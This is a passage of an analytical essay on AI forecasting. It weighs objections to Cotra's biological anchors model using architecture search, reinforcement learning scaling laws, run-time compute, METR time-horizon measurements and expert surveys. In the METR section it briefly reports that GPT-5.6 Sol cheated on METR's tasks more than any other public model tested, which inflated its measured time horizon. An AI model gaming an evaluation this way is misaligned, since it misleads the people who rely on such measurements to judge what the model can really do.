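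### Lin's review

Jennifer Lin wrote the most developed version of the objection in an April 2022 review of Cotra's report. The review won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Lin was a theoretical physicist before joining the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and she later moved into interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks. Her background was close to machine learning, but she did not train large models for a living.

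Lin doubted that the architectures of the time would scale to human-level AI. In *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top*, she explained that they were mostly feedforward (information passes from input to output without looping back), which she thought allowed too few patterns of information flow. She also expected that a language model with the best possible score on all existing text would still fall far short of human level. She thought new breakthroughs would be necessary and would arrive in anywhere from ten to 500 years.

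Her review supported this with a theory of the simplest feedforward networks, which in practice seem to behave like a linear model with a very large set of features. Such a network can learn to add numbers of the lengths it has seen but still fail on longer ones, although the rule is the same. A reader objected that other architectures of 2020 had memory, which these networks lack. Lin agreed that her result didn't cover those architectures, which were the ones that mattered. She had wanted to show how someone might prove a limit of this kind.

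Lin's other argument was that the evolution anchor gives no upper bound on the computation needed. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) summarises her as arguing that rerunning evolution requires a complex environment, a space of architectures to search, and bodies that connect the architectures to the environment. She thought evolution had searched a far larger space than the algorithms of 2020 cover, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". Brains mix feedforward and feedback signals, update their state by complicated rules, and change their wiring during life.

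A simple case shows why this matters. If a search picks designs at random and tests each one, then:

expected cost = cost of testing one design / share of designs that work

If researchers define the search space too narrowly, it may contain no working design, and then no amount of computation is enough. In a very broad space, working designs may be extremely rare. If one test takes as much computation as a human lifetime, 10^24 FLOP, the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP allows 10^17 tests. That is enough to get about 56 bits of a design right by luck, while the human genome holds about six billion bits. Evolution succeeded because selection keeps small improvements and builds on them. A rerun would therefore need a space in which small improvements lead towards intelligence, and Lin is right that nobody knew how to construct one.

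One reader replied that the dispute came down to intuition. By this reader's account, Lin gave about a 50% chance that the brain relies on some architecture researchers could not find even with evolution's computation, Cotra gave 10%, and the reader thought even 5% generous. Cotra had written that 25% might be defensible but that she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more, since hardly any experts had considered what such an enormous training run could do. Scaling her published forecast by the remaining probability shows what is at stake:

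| Chance that not even evolution's computation would be enough | Transformative AI by 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Cotra) | 47% | 78% |
| 25% | 39% | 65% |
| 50% | 26% | 43% |

The objection depends on a probability that nobody knew how to measure. If that probability is set at 50%, Cotra's model doesn't reach even odds of transformative AI this century. Few other objections can change the forecast as much.

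The researcher Carl Shulman gave a different kind of reply. He was answering Yudkowsky's argument about paradigm shifts, but his point also applies here. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he held that better hardware leads to better software, because researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after they have the computing power to run them. The Transformer fits this account because its advantage over older networks grows with training compute, so someone with the computers of 2005 would have had much less reason to prefer it.

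### The cost of simulating an environment

The evolution anchor includes the computation done by nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Lin raised this objection, as did the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2022) in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Cotra had considered the environment's computation and left it out. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Sempere's post, she argued that the environment requires almost no computation when a model is trained on text or images, and that game-playing programs used about as much computation as the games themselves.

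A commenter there calculated that adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s to simulate the environment would hardly change the evolution anchor's total. Spread over the Earth's surface, this gives every ten-metre square about 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly the compute of a high-end graphics card. That might be plenty for simulating a landscape. But if each worm needs its own detailed surroundings, the same compute provides only a few thousand FLOP/s per worm, and the commenter estimated that simulating those surroundings properly would add about seven orders of magnitude.

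Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates that differ far more widely:

| What the estimate covers | Computation over about a billion years |
|---|---|
| A world like the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The atmosphere, as a supercomputer simulates it | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| All the computation that Earth's energy supply could plausibly have supported | 10^45 FLOP |
| Every atom of the living things and their surroundings, at one FLOP per atom per second | 10^60 FLOP |

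The first two are negligible next to 10^41, but the last would make a rerun infeasible. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could produce intelligence and made little progress.

None of this changes Cotra's median much. She gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10%, and on her projections only about half of its range becomes affordable by 2100. Removing it would therefore lower her probability of transformative AI by roughly five percentage points for 2100 and by almost nothing for 2050. Hobbhahn cut the anchor's weight to 3% for the opposite reason, that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient and researchers have better ones. The compute needed to simulate the environment matters mainly to people who use the anchor as an upper bound.

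### What researchers knew about automated search

Machine learning researchers had been trying to automate the design of networks for years. Esteban Real of Google Brain wrote in *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) that the motive was the years of difficult research experts needed to design a network, which then usually did one task. The field's best-known early result came from Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, also at Google, in 2016. They had one network propose designs for others, trained 12,800 of the proposals on 800 graphics processors, and found an image classifier about as good as the best human designs.

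By 2020 several groups had found that the algorithms guiding architecture searches contributed little. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed in 2019 that random search, with a few standard compute-saving techniques, did at least as well as a leading method on a language task and an image task. Kaicheng Yu and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best search algorithms performed on average about as well as picking architectures at random.

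Random choice works well because people had already narrowed the search to mostly decent designs. Real and colleagues (2020) wrote that modern studies had used only "constrained search spaces heavily reliant on human design", typically with expert-built layers as the pieces. Their own project, AutoML-Zero, started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, and evolution rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them. But good algorithms in that space could be as rare as one in 10^12, and the tasks were tiny image problems.

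All of this was available to outsiders. *Born to Learn* (2017), a survey of attempts to evolve networks that learn, already listed very large search spaces and the computation needed to simulate evolution as open problems. Cotra had looked into it too, and told Filan that she lowered the genome anchor's weight partly because neural architecture search "didn't seem to have worked that well". Filan mentioned HyperNEAT, in which a small evolved network sets the weights of a large one, as a favourite idea that almost certainly doesn't work.

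Her verdict was slightly harsh, because an automated search produced EfficientNet-B0, although from building blocks that people had designed. That network was behind the 44-fold reduction in compute in her main source on algorithmic progress, so her estimate of that progress already included one of the method's successes. More seriously, she applied the lesson only to the genome anchor. If automated search works only where people have already narrowed the space, that counts at least as much against rerunning evolution, which she relied on for her 90% confidence that some amount of computation would be enough.

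### How people and AI systems have found designs since

Researchers still find most of the important designs by having an idea and testing it, as they did with mixture-of-experts layers, forms of attention that need less compute, and training on reasoning problems. Automated search has contributed refinements. In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google searched over variations of the Transformer and found, among other things, that squaring the output of the ReLU activation function helps. The volunteers racing to train a small GPT-2-style model later adopted this change.

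Steven Byrnes had argued for this division of labour in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He expected people to write learning algorithms they understand and to use automated search for settings that are easier to test than to work out. One of his examples was a Google project that searched for new reinforcement learning algorithms. By his calculation, the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, and people had written all the surrounding code.

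Cotra's training figures cover a single final run, but human designers also need computation for failed attempts. In a review of her draft, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the economist David Roodman suggested modeling two levels of training at once, with each complete training run counting as one step in a larger search over designs. The correction is probably small. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and only a minority of it on the final runs of models it released. If the search uses ten times as much computation as the final run, including it delays the forecast by a little under two years, assuming computation grows 3.6-fold a year.

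In 2025 AI systems began to do part of the search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. The changes are less random than in earlier evolutionary methods because the models have learned from human-written code. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and sped up a piece of code enough to cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. By the waiting-time formula, a 1% saving brings the forecast forward by about three days. A person still has to supply the starting program and the scoring method, and AlphaEvolve did not produce a successor to the Transformer.

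That year, Yixiu Liu and colleagues built a system to search for architectures directly. It ran 1,773 experiments without human help and produced 106 designs that the researchers considered better than existing ones. All were variants of a kind of attention that uses less compute than the standard kind, and they were tested in small models, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

AlphaEvolve's saving on Gemini is a small example of AI speeding up its own development, an effect that Davidson's model includes and Cotra's leaves out.

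### Whether the Transformer's long run settles the matter

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and nine years later nearly every large language model still uses some version of it. This is evidence against the prediction that the architectures of 2020 would stall early. Lin's worry about information flow was partly right, since a Transformer passes information forward only once for each word it produces. Reasoning models get around this by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, which gives them a loop and a memory. That could count as the kind of breakthrough Lin said was missing, but it arrived within about three years of her review and did not require a new architecture.

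Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, however, so a sceptic can still say that the remaining progress requires the missing design. How much the record should change their mind depends on when they expected Transformers to fall short. Suppose someone in 2022 thought there was a 50% chance that a necessary design was missing, and that progress like that of the following years had a 25% chance of happening if they were right and a 75% chance if they were wrong. They should now lower their 50% to 25%. Someone who expected Transformers to do well until the last step and then fail should not have changed their estimate at all, though they ought to be able to name a task that Transformers will fail at.

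On that last version of the objection, the Transformer's success only postpones the question. It still weakens the case for a long delay. If models built on the Transformer can do a large share of AI research, they can help look for a better architecture, and the search could take less time than it would with human researchers alone. Lin's range of ten to 500 years rested on breakthroughs being impossible to predict. They still are, but the possibility that AI will help with the search is a reason to put less weight on the far end of that range.

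## Checking the training practice objection

Once developers have an architecture, they still have to choose what to train it on, in what order, and how soon to give it feedback. Two developers can spend the same number of FLOP on the same network and end up with very different systems. Practitioners objected that a forecast based on a FLOP total leaves out these choices. Cotra's model does include one guess about training, the effective horizon length, but no experiment supported it when she wrote the report.

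### From a word to a year

Cotra defined the effective horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to its parameters made the model better or worse. A data point can therefore be a single word for a language model and a whole game for a program learning StarCraft. If the task is to work on a problem for an hour and hand in an answer, the data point is an hour of work.

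For Cotra's central model, the training formula gives:

| One data point | Horizon in subjective seconds | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| About a word | 1 | 6.5 × 10^30 |
| A ten-minute game | 600 | 4 × 10^33 |
| An hour-long problem | 3,600 | 2 × 10^34 |
| A year-long project | 3 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^38 |

Cotra's full range of horizon lengths runs from one second to 32 years, or nine orders of magnitude. Effective compute would take 16 years to grow by that factor if it multiplied by 3.6 each year, and about nine years if it multiplied by 10.7. Running a company or a research programme brings feedback only after months, which suggests a long horizon. But a model might learn most of what it needs from short tasks and apply it to long ones, which would suggest a short horizon. Cotra called for research on the question.

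### Testing the guess

Some practitioners have checked this objection. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) reported experiments they had run at OpenAI on how much training different tasks need. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, such as a game, and adjusts its parameters to earn more reward.

The team first needed a measure of progress, because game scores don't rise smoothly. In the shooting game StarPilot, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score five or ten, but not much more to score 15 or 20. They therefore rated each trained program by the least compute that a network of any size in the same family needed to reach the same score, and called this measure intrinsic performance.

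They used three kinds of environment. The first was a set of simple video games (CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot), each in an easy and a hard version, with 200 million interactions per run. The second was a one-against-one version of Dota 2, with between 14 and 83 billion interactions. The third was an artificial task built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which the program sees a digit and has to name it. For each of these they trained networks of many sizes. Apart from an early phase of training, one formula fitted the results:

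I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each environment. Like the loss formula for language models, this formula has one term for the effect of too small a network and another for the effect of too little experience.

The formula also gives the best network size for a given amount of compute. This size grew as compute to the power of 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the environment. Compute is proportional to network size times data, so if size grows as compute to the power a, data grows as compute to the power 1 − a. The data needed therefore grows as network size to the power (1 − a)/a, which ranges from 0.25 to 1.5. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 is in this range, but so is almost any other value she might have picked, and the team warned against taking their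 exponents literally.

The digit task tested the horizon itself. The program gets a reward as soon as it names a digit correctly, and the next digit is random, so its answers never affect later rewards. The team then made the learning algorithm treat the answers as if they did affect later rewards. With a horizon h of 1, the algorithm credits each reward to the latest answer only. With a horizon of 100, it spreads the credit over roughly the last hundred answers, nearly all of which had no effect on that reward. The task is the same, but learning which answers were good becomes harder.

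In theory, the noise in each parameter adjustment should then be

noise = Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise in the task itself and Π measures the noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1 the bracket is zero. At larger values it grows almost in step with h. Averaging over twice as many examples cancels twice the noise, so the number of samples should be a fixed part plus a part proportional to the horizon. The team varied h from 1 to 256 and counted how many interactions the program needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts closely followed this pattern, though less closely for short horizons and large networks. At the very shortest horizons, a longer horizon even reduced the number of samples, which they suspected was due to a badly tuned setting.

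Suppose, for example, that a task has a fixed part of one million samples and needs another 10,000 for each unit of horizon:

| Horizon | Fixed part plus proportional part | If the total at horizon 1 simply scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million | 1.01 million |
| 100 | 2 million | 101 million |
| 10,000 | 101 million | 10.1 billion |

Raising the horizon from 1 to 100 doubles the number of samples needed, whereas simple scaling would multiply it by 100. Beyond a horizon of about 10,000, the fixed part hardly affects the total, and a tenfold longer horizon needs almost ten times as many samples. The saving compared with simple scaling then stays at a factor of about 100, which shortens the wait by 3.6 years in the waiting-time formula at the growth Cotra's school expected. That factor depends entirely on the ratio of the two parts, which I made up for the example.

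Nobody has measured that ratio for a realistic task. Hilton and his colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible outside toy problems.

The comparison between environments supports Cotra's use of a large multiplier. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task with a horizon of 1, although the exponents are nearly the same. An earlier study found a smaller gap, with small images needing about 20 times as much training as text. Growth of 3.6 times a year would take about six years to cover a factor of 2,000. Hilton and colleagues thought delayed feedback could plausibly explain such gaps, but they didn't measure how much of this one it explains. Dota 2 also differs from naming digits in many other ways.

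They also roughly estimated that a person might need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to play as well as an extremely large network would after five billion interactions, which makes the person 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. Cotra had used a factor of 1,000 in the lifetime anchor. But the networks were trained from scratch, and the team expected the gap to be smaller for models that had already learned something useful.

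The digit task leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. A program doesn't have to explore to find which actions earn a reward, and it gets a reward signal at every step, whereas a novelist or drug designer may wait years for one. The team also took snapshots from single training runs instead of tuning a separate run for each compute budget, which Hoffmann's team had found to matter for language models. Some of the larger networks had not trained long enough to give reliable exponents.

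In a comment about the paper, Hilton wrote that its effect on timelines depends on what a reader had expected, and he did not think it made them shorter or longer overall. Someone who expected training data to be simply proportional to the horizon should lower their estimate, but someone who had forgotten about sparse rewards might have to raise it. The paper also supports the assumptions behind the neural-network anchors, and putting more weight on those anchors could move a forecast either way.

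### Whether long tasks need long feedback

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, criticized the concept of an effective horizon length itself. One reason to doubt it is that people learn to run year-long projects without first finishing millions of them. They learn most of the skills from shorter tasks, read about other people's mistakes, and notice that a project is going badly long before it fails. A defender of the concept can reply that people inherit learning machinery that evolution tuned over a vast number of lifetimes. But a model trained on human writing also inherits a great deal, so the reply doesn't show that the model needs to learn from long tasks directly.

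Later research on reinforcement learning also distinguishes the length of a task from the difficulty of learning it. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2023) analysed 155 simple environments, mostly from games, in which they could calculate the best action exactly. Standard algorithms tended to succeed where the action that looks best assuming random play afterwards is also the best action overall. They defined their own "effective horizon" as roughly the number of steps a program must look ahead before this becomes true, so a game with hundreds of moves can have a horizon of one.

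The length of a task can still be a serious obstacle. Seohong Park and colleagues (2025) trained programs on recorded behaviour in simulated tasks, using datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. On long and complex tasks, standard methods stopped improving well short of full success, however much data they had. Methods that shortened the horizon, such as by giving the program intermediate goals, did much better. Cotra was right that long horizons require a lot of compute, but her model treats the horizon as a fixed property of the task, although engineers can often shorten it.

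### Cheap lessons first

Developers of large language models found a way to do most of the training at the shortest possible horizon. They first train the model to predict the next word, which gives it feedback at every word. They then use reinforcement learning on longer tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. This stage is part of post-training, which is all training after the first large run on text.

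DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from 2025, shows that training a network by rewarding correct answers can take little computing compared with the training that comes before it. DeepSeek started with a network of 671 billion parameters that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then gave the network problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and rewarded correct final answers without grading the steps in between. The network's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. This second stage took 10,400 rounds of 512 attempts each, or about five million attempts, and used roughly 4% as many chip-hours as the first.

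Cotra's formula implies that a network of this size, trained from scratch, needs about 5 × 10^12 data points. R1-Zero's training used about a millionth as many attempts at full problems, because the model had already learned mathematics and programming from text. But a competition problem takes a good student several minutes, so this result doesn't show that the same method would work for tasks lasting months.

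Models also still need a lot of compute to learn from delayed feedback. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that reinforcement learning gives frontier models between a thousand and a million times less information per FLOP than next-word prediction, because the model has to write a long answer before learning whether it was right. Cotra's multiplier was meant to capture much the same problem. Developers got around it because they needed only a little information from reinforcement learning.

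If this recipe is enough for transformative AI, most of the compute required is that of the short-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of 20%. Moving from the medium-horizon median to the short-horizon median lowers the requirement by 3.5 orders of magnitude. That brings the date forward by about six years at growth of 3.6 times a year, or a little over three at 10.7 times. This complaint has the clearest effect on the forecast of all those about training practice. Some of the evidence for it was public in 2020, since DeepMind had trained AlphaStar to imitate human StarCraft players before using reinforcement learning.

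### More computation at run time

Developers also found that a trained model does better if it uses more computation to answer. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, solved 74% of problems on the same kind of mathematics competition with one attempt each. With no additional training compute, the score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when it used a separate scoring program to pick the best of 1,000.

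Cotra's model includes a figure for how much compute an AI system uses per subjective second, but not for how many seconds it spends thinking. People who worked on game-playing programs already knew this mattered, because the best chess and Go programs search through possible moves while they play. Andy Jones measured the trade-off for the board game Hex in 2021. Within limits, ten times more training compute allowed a program to play equally well with about 15 times less compute at run time. If the same rate held for language models, thinking 15 times longer would replace a tenfold increase in training compute, or a little under two years of growth.

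OpenAI made GPT-5 more capable than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and GPT-4.5 more than 10^26. GPT-5, released about six months after GPT-4.5, took about 5 × 10^25. GPT-5 scored 86% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71% for GPT-4.5, and 75% on a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 38% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had used much more reinforcement learning on GPT-5 and let it think before answering.

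A forecaster can record this as algorithmic progress, since GPT-5 did more with less than half the training compute. But the size of the gain depends on how long the model thinks. The same model has different abilities under short and long time limits, even though its training compute is the same, so no single multiplier on training compute describes both cases.

In his February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treated this as a minor kink in a mostly smooth trend. He wrote that it affected something Cotra hadn't measured and was probably too small to matter in a forecast spanning twelve orders of magnitude. The LessWrong user who called run-time computation close to a new paradigm argued that it broke the model's premise of a stable relationship between training compute and capability. Previously, a developer with more compute trained a larger model, which also cost more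 to run. Now the developer can divide the extra compute between training and thinking time.

The reply is right about the premise, and Alexander is probably right about the date. One reader of the reply pointed out that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace training. By Cotra's figures, a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would cost $360 an hour at 2020 prices and about $22 an hour at her projected 2030 prices. If it needed to think a hundred times longer than a person, work that takes a person an hour would cost over $2,000 in 2030, but only about $9 at her projected 2050 prices. Long thinking can therefore produce impressive results early, but it won't be widely used until computing gets cheaper or models get smaller.

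### Measuring what the trained system can do

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by measuring finished systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the most widely used measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

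METR's time horizon describes the tasks that a trained model can do, however its developers trained it, while Cotra's effective horizon length is a multiplier on the data needed for training. Alexander treats the two as the same when he concludes that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks lasting seconds or hours. The short-horizon anchor predicts that a network about the size of a brain would be transformative after about 10^31 FLOP of short-horizon training. A model trained on 10^27 FLOP, with algorithms that had improved threefold a year since 2020, would still fall short of that by a factor of more than ten. If anything, the fact that models trained mostly on next-word prediction can now do tasks that take people many hours is evidence for the anchor.

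METR's original paper found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring a sudden jump, but progress was only about 50% faster than its historical rate.

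| Model | When METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (95% interval: 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how one counts cheating |

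Cotra, who now works at METR, again underestimated progress. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, she wrote that the result for Opus 4.6 already made that guess look much too conservative, although she didn't take the exact figure literally.

The recent figures are imprecise mainly because METR has too few long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR also had to estimate how long most of the longest tasks take people. In the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January, people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks.

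METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. According to R&D World, the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

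The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include the uncertainty in human completion times. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't necessarily mean steady progress, because raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

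A time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean an AI can do any eight-hour job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. They suit a new hire or contractor with no knowledge of the project better than an experienced employee. In a note on the measure's limits, one of the original paper's main authors at METR reported that time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. The author also warned that halving the number of failures doesn't necessarily halve the human work, because the remaining failures may be harder to fix.

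Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies reported for their own work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. That delay would matter a lot for a forecast of 2027 but very little for one of 2050. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

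In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of long tasks with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

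### Time horizons in place of anchors

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues released in December 2025, keeps the outline of Cotra's forecast but replaces the brain with METR's measure. It forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster chooses a time horizon that such an AI would need and extends METR's trend to that point to find the effective compute required. The model then projects when effective compute will reach that level, allowing for AI speeding up the research.

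This deals with much of the training practice objection. METR tests systems after their developers have done all the post-training, and lets them think at run time, so the trend includes gains from both. A forecaster no longer needs to guess an effective horizon length. The trend could still mislead if some of its recent speed came from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can't keep growing so fast once it takes up a large share of the compute budget.

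The forecaster also has to make two new guesses, about how long a time horizon is enough and whether each doubling is easier than the last. Suppose the 80% time horizon is one hour, it doubles every four months, and an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That takes 11 doublings, or 44 months. Raising the requirement to three years adds only about six months. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 11 doublings take only 27 months, and the time horizon grows without limit within 40 months. METR's author noted that changing the model's assumption about whether doublings get easier could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

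*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of new METR results, and lowered the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By August the group had come to see the reliance on time horizons as a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

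months to wait = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that the doubling time was five months. This gives 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The uplift figure is uncertain. A METR study measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because enthusiastic users were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported a speedup of about four times. All three methods gave similar dates, but the three forecasters' overall medians still differed, at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

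The *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, gave the group another check on its forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%.

Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup so soon. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's whole human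 research staff, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They named METR's estimate as the biggest reason for the change in their forecasts.

METR's capability update, published ten days later, is a reason for caution about that date. METR had asked models to design new evaluations, a task that depends on research judgement and has no answer a program can check. Its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A superhuman researcher would need to do this kind of work well, and reinforcement learning is harder to use for it because success is slow or difficult to confirm.

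## Weighing what machine learning researchers say as a group

Most of the objections so far come from individual posts, papers and comments. Surveys are the best way to check whether practitioners object as a group, because the field has tens of thousands of people. In those surveys, most researchers doubted that scaling would be enough, but the dates they gave for advanced AI were close to Cotra's.

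### What researchers think drives progress

Grace, Stewart and colleagues describe the largest survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they wrote to about 18,500 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered.

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to estimate how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of one input: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training datasets, funding, or progress in algorithms. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. But the answers for the five inputs were fairly close together, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing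 is the dominant driver.

The ranking is hard to interpret because "half" meant different things for different inputs. For researcher effort it meant half as much work, but for computing costs it meant half the fall on a logarithmic scale, so if computing had become 16 times cheaper, respondents were to imagine it only four times cheaper. Suspiciously many respondents also answered 0% or 100%, so some may have misunderstood the question.

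By Epoch AI's figures, physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Measured in orders of magnitude, halving the growth in physical computation would remove 27% of the growth in effective compute, and halving algorithmic progress would remove 23%. The respondents ranked the two in the same order. But the question was only about the price of computing, and halving Cotra's rate of price decline would remove just 6%. Respondents may have been thinking of computation as a whole, which has grown mostly because developers spent more on it. If so, their view of the past decade was close to the one behind effective compute, in which computation and algorithms matter about equally.

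Researchers had considered computing less important a few years earlier. In *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019), 51.2% of participants thought that unlimited computation would at least double the rate of progress in AI research, so nearly half expected a smaller effect. Cotra put 90% on the premise that enough computation would produce transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, which implies a far larger effect. Disagreement with her premise was therefore widespread before she published it.

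### Whether scaling is enough

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced large language models, taken a few months before ChatGPT came out. One statement in the survey was that scaling up established techniques, with the computing and data that might exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in the field. Of 327 respondents with at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences, 17% agreed, though on average they had guessed that 47% would.

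Researchers therefore thought their field was about evenly split on the claim, when a large majority rejected it. They also expected "hardware and data scaling" to be their colleagues' most common choice for the most influential area of progress over the next ten years, but more people chose problem formulation and task design. A critic of scaling in 2022 might have thought they were in the minority when most of their colleagues agreed with them.

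The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found similar doubts three years later. In its panel report, AAAI (2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the 475 respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies. Outsiders can easily miss how common this view is. For example, an investor writing in MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism* had hardly come across any committed sceptics of scaling laws.

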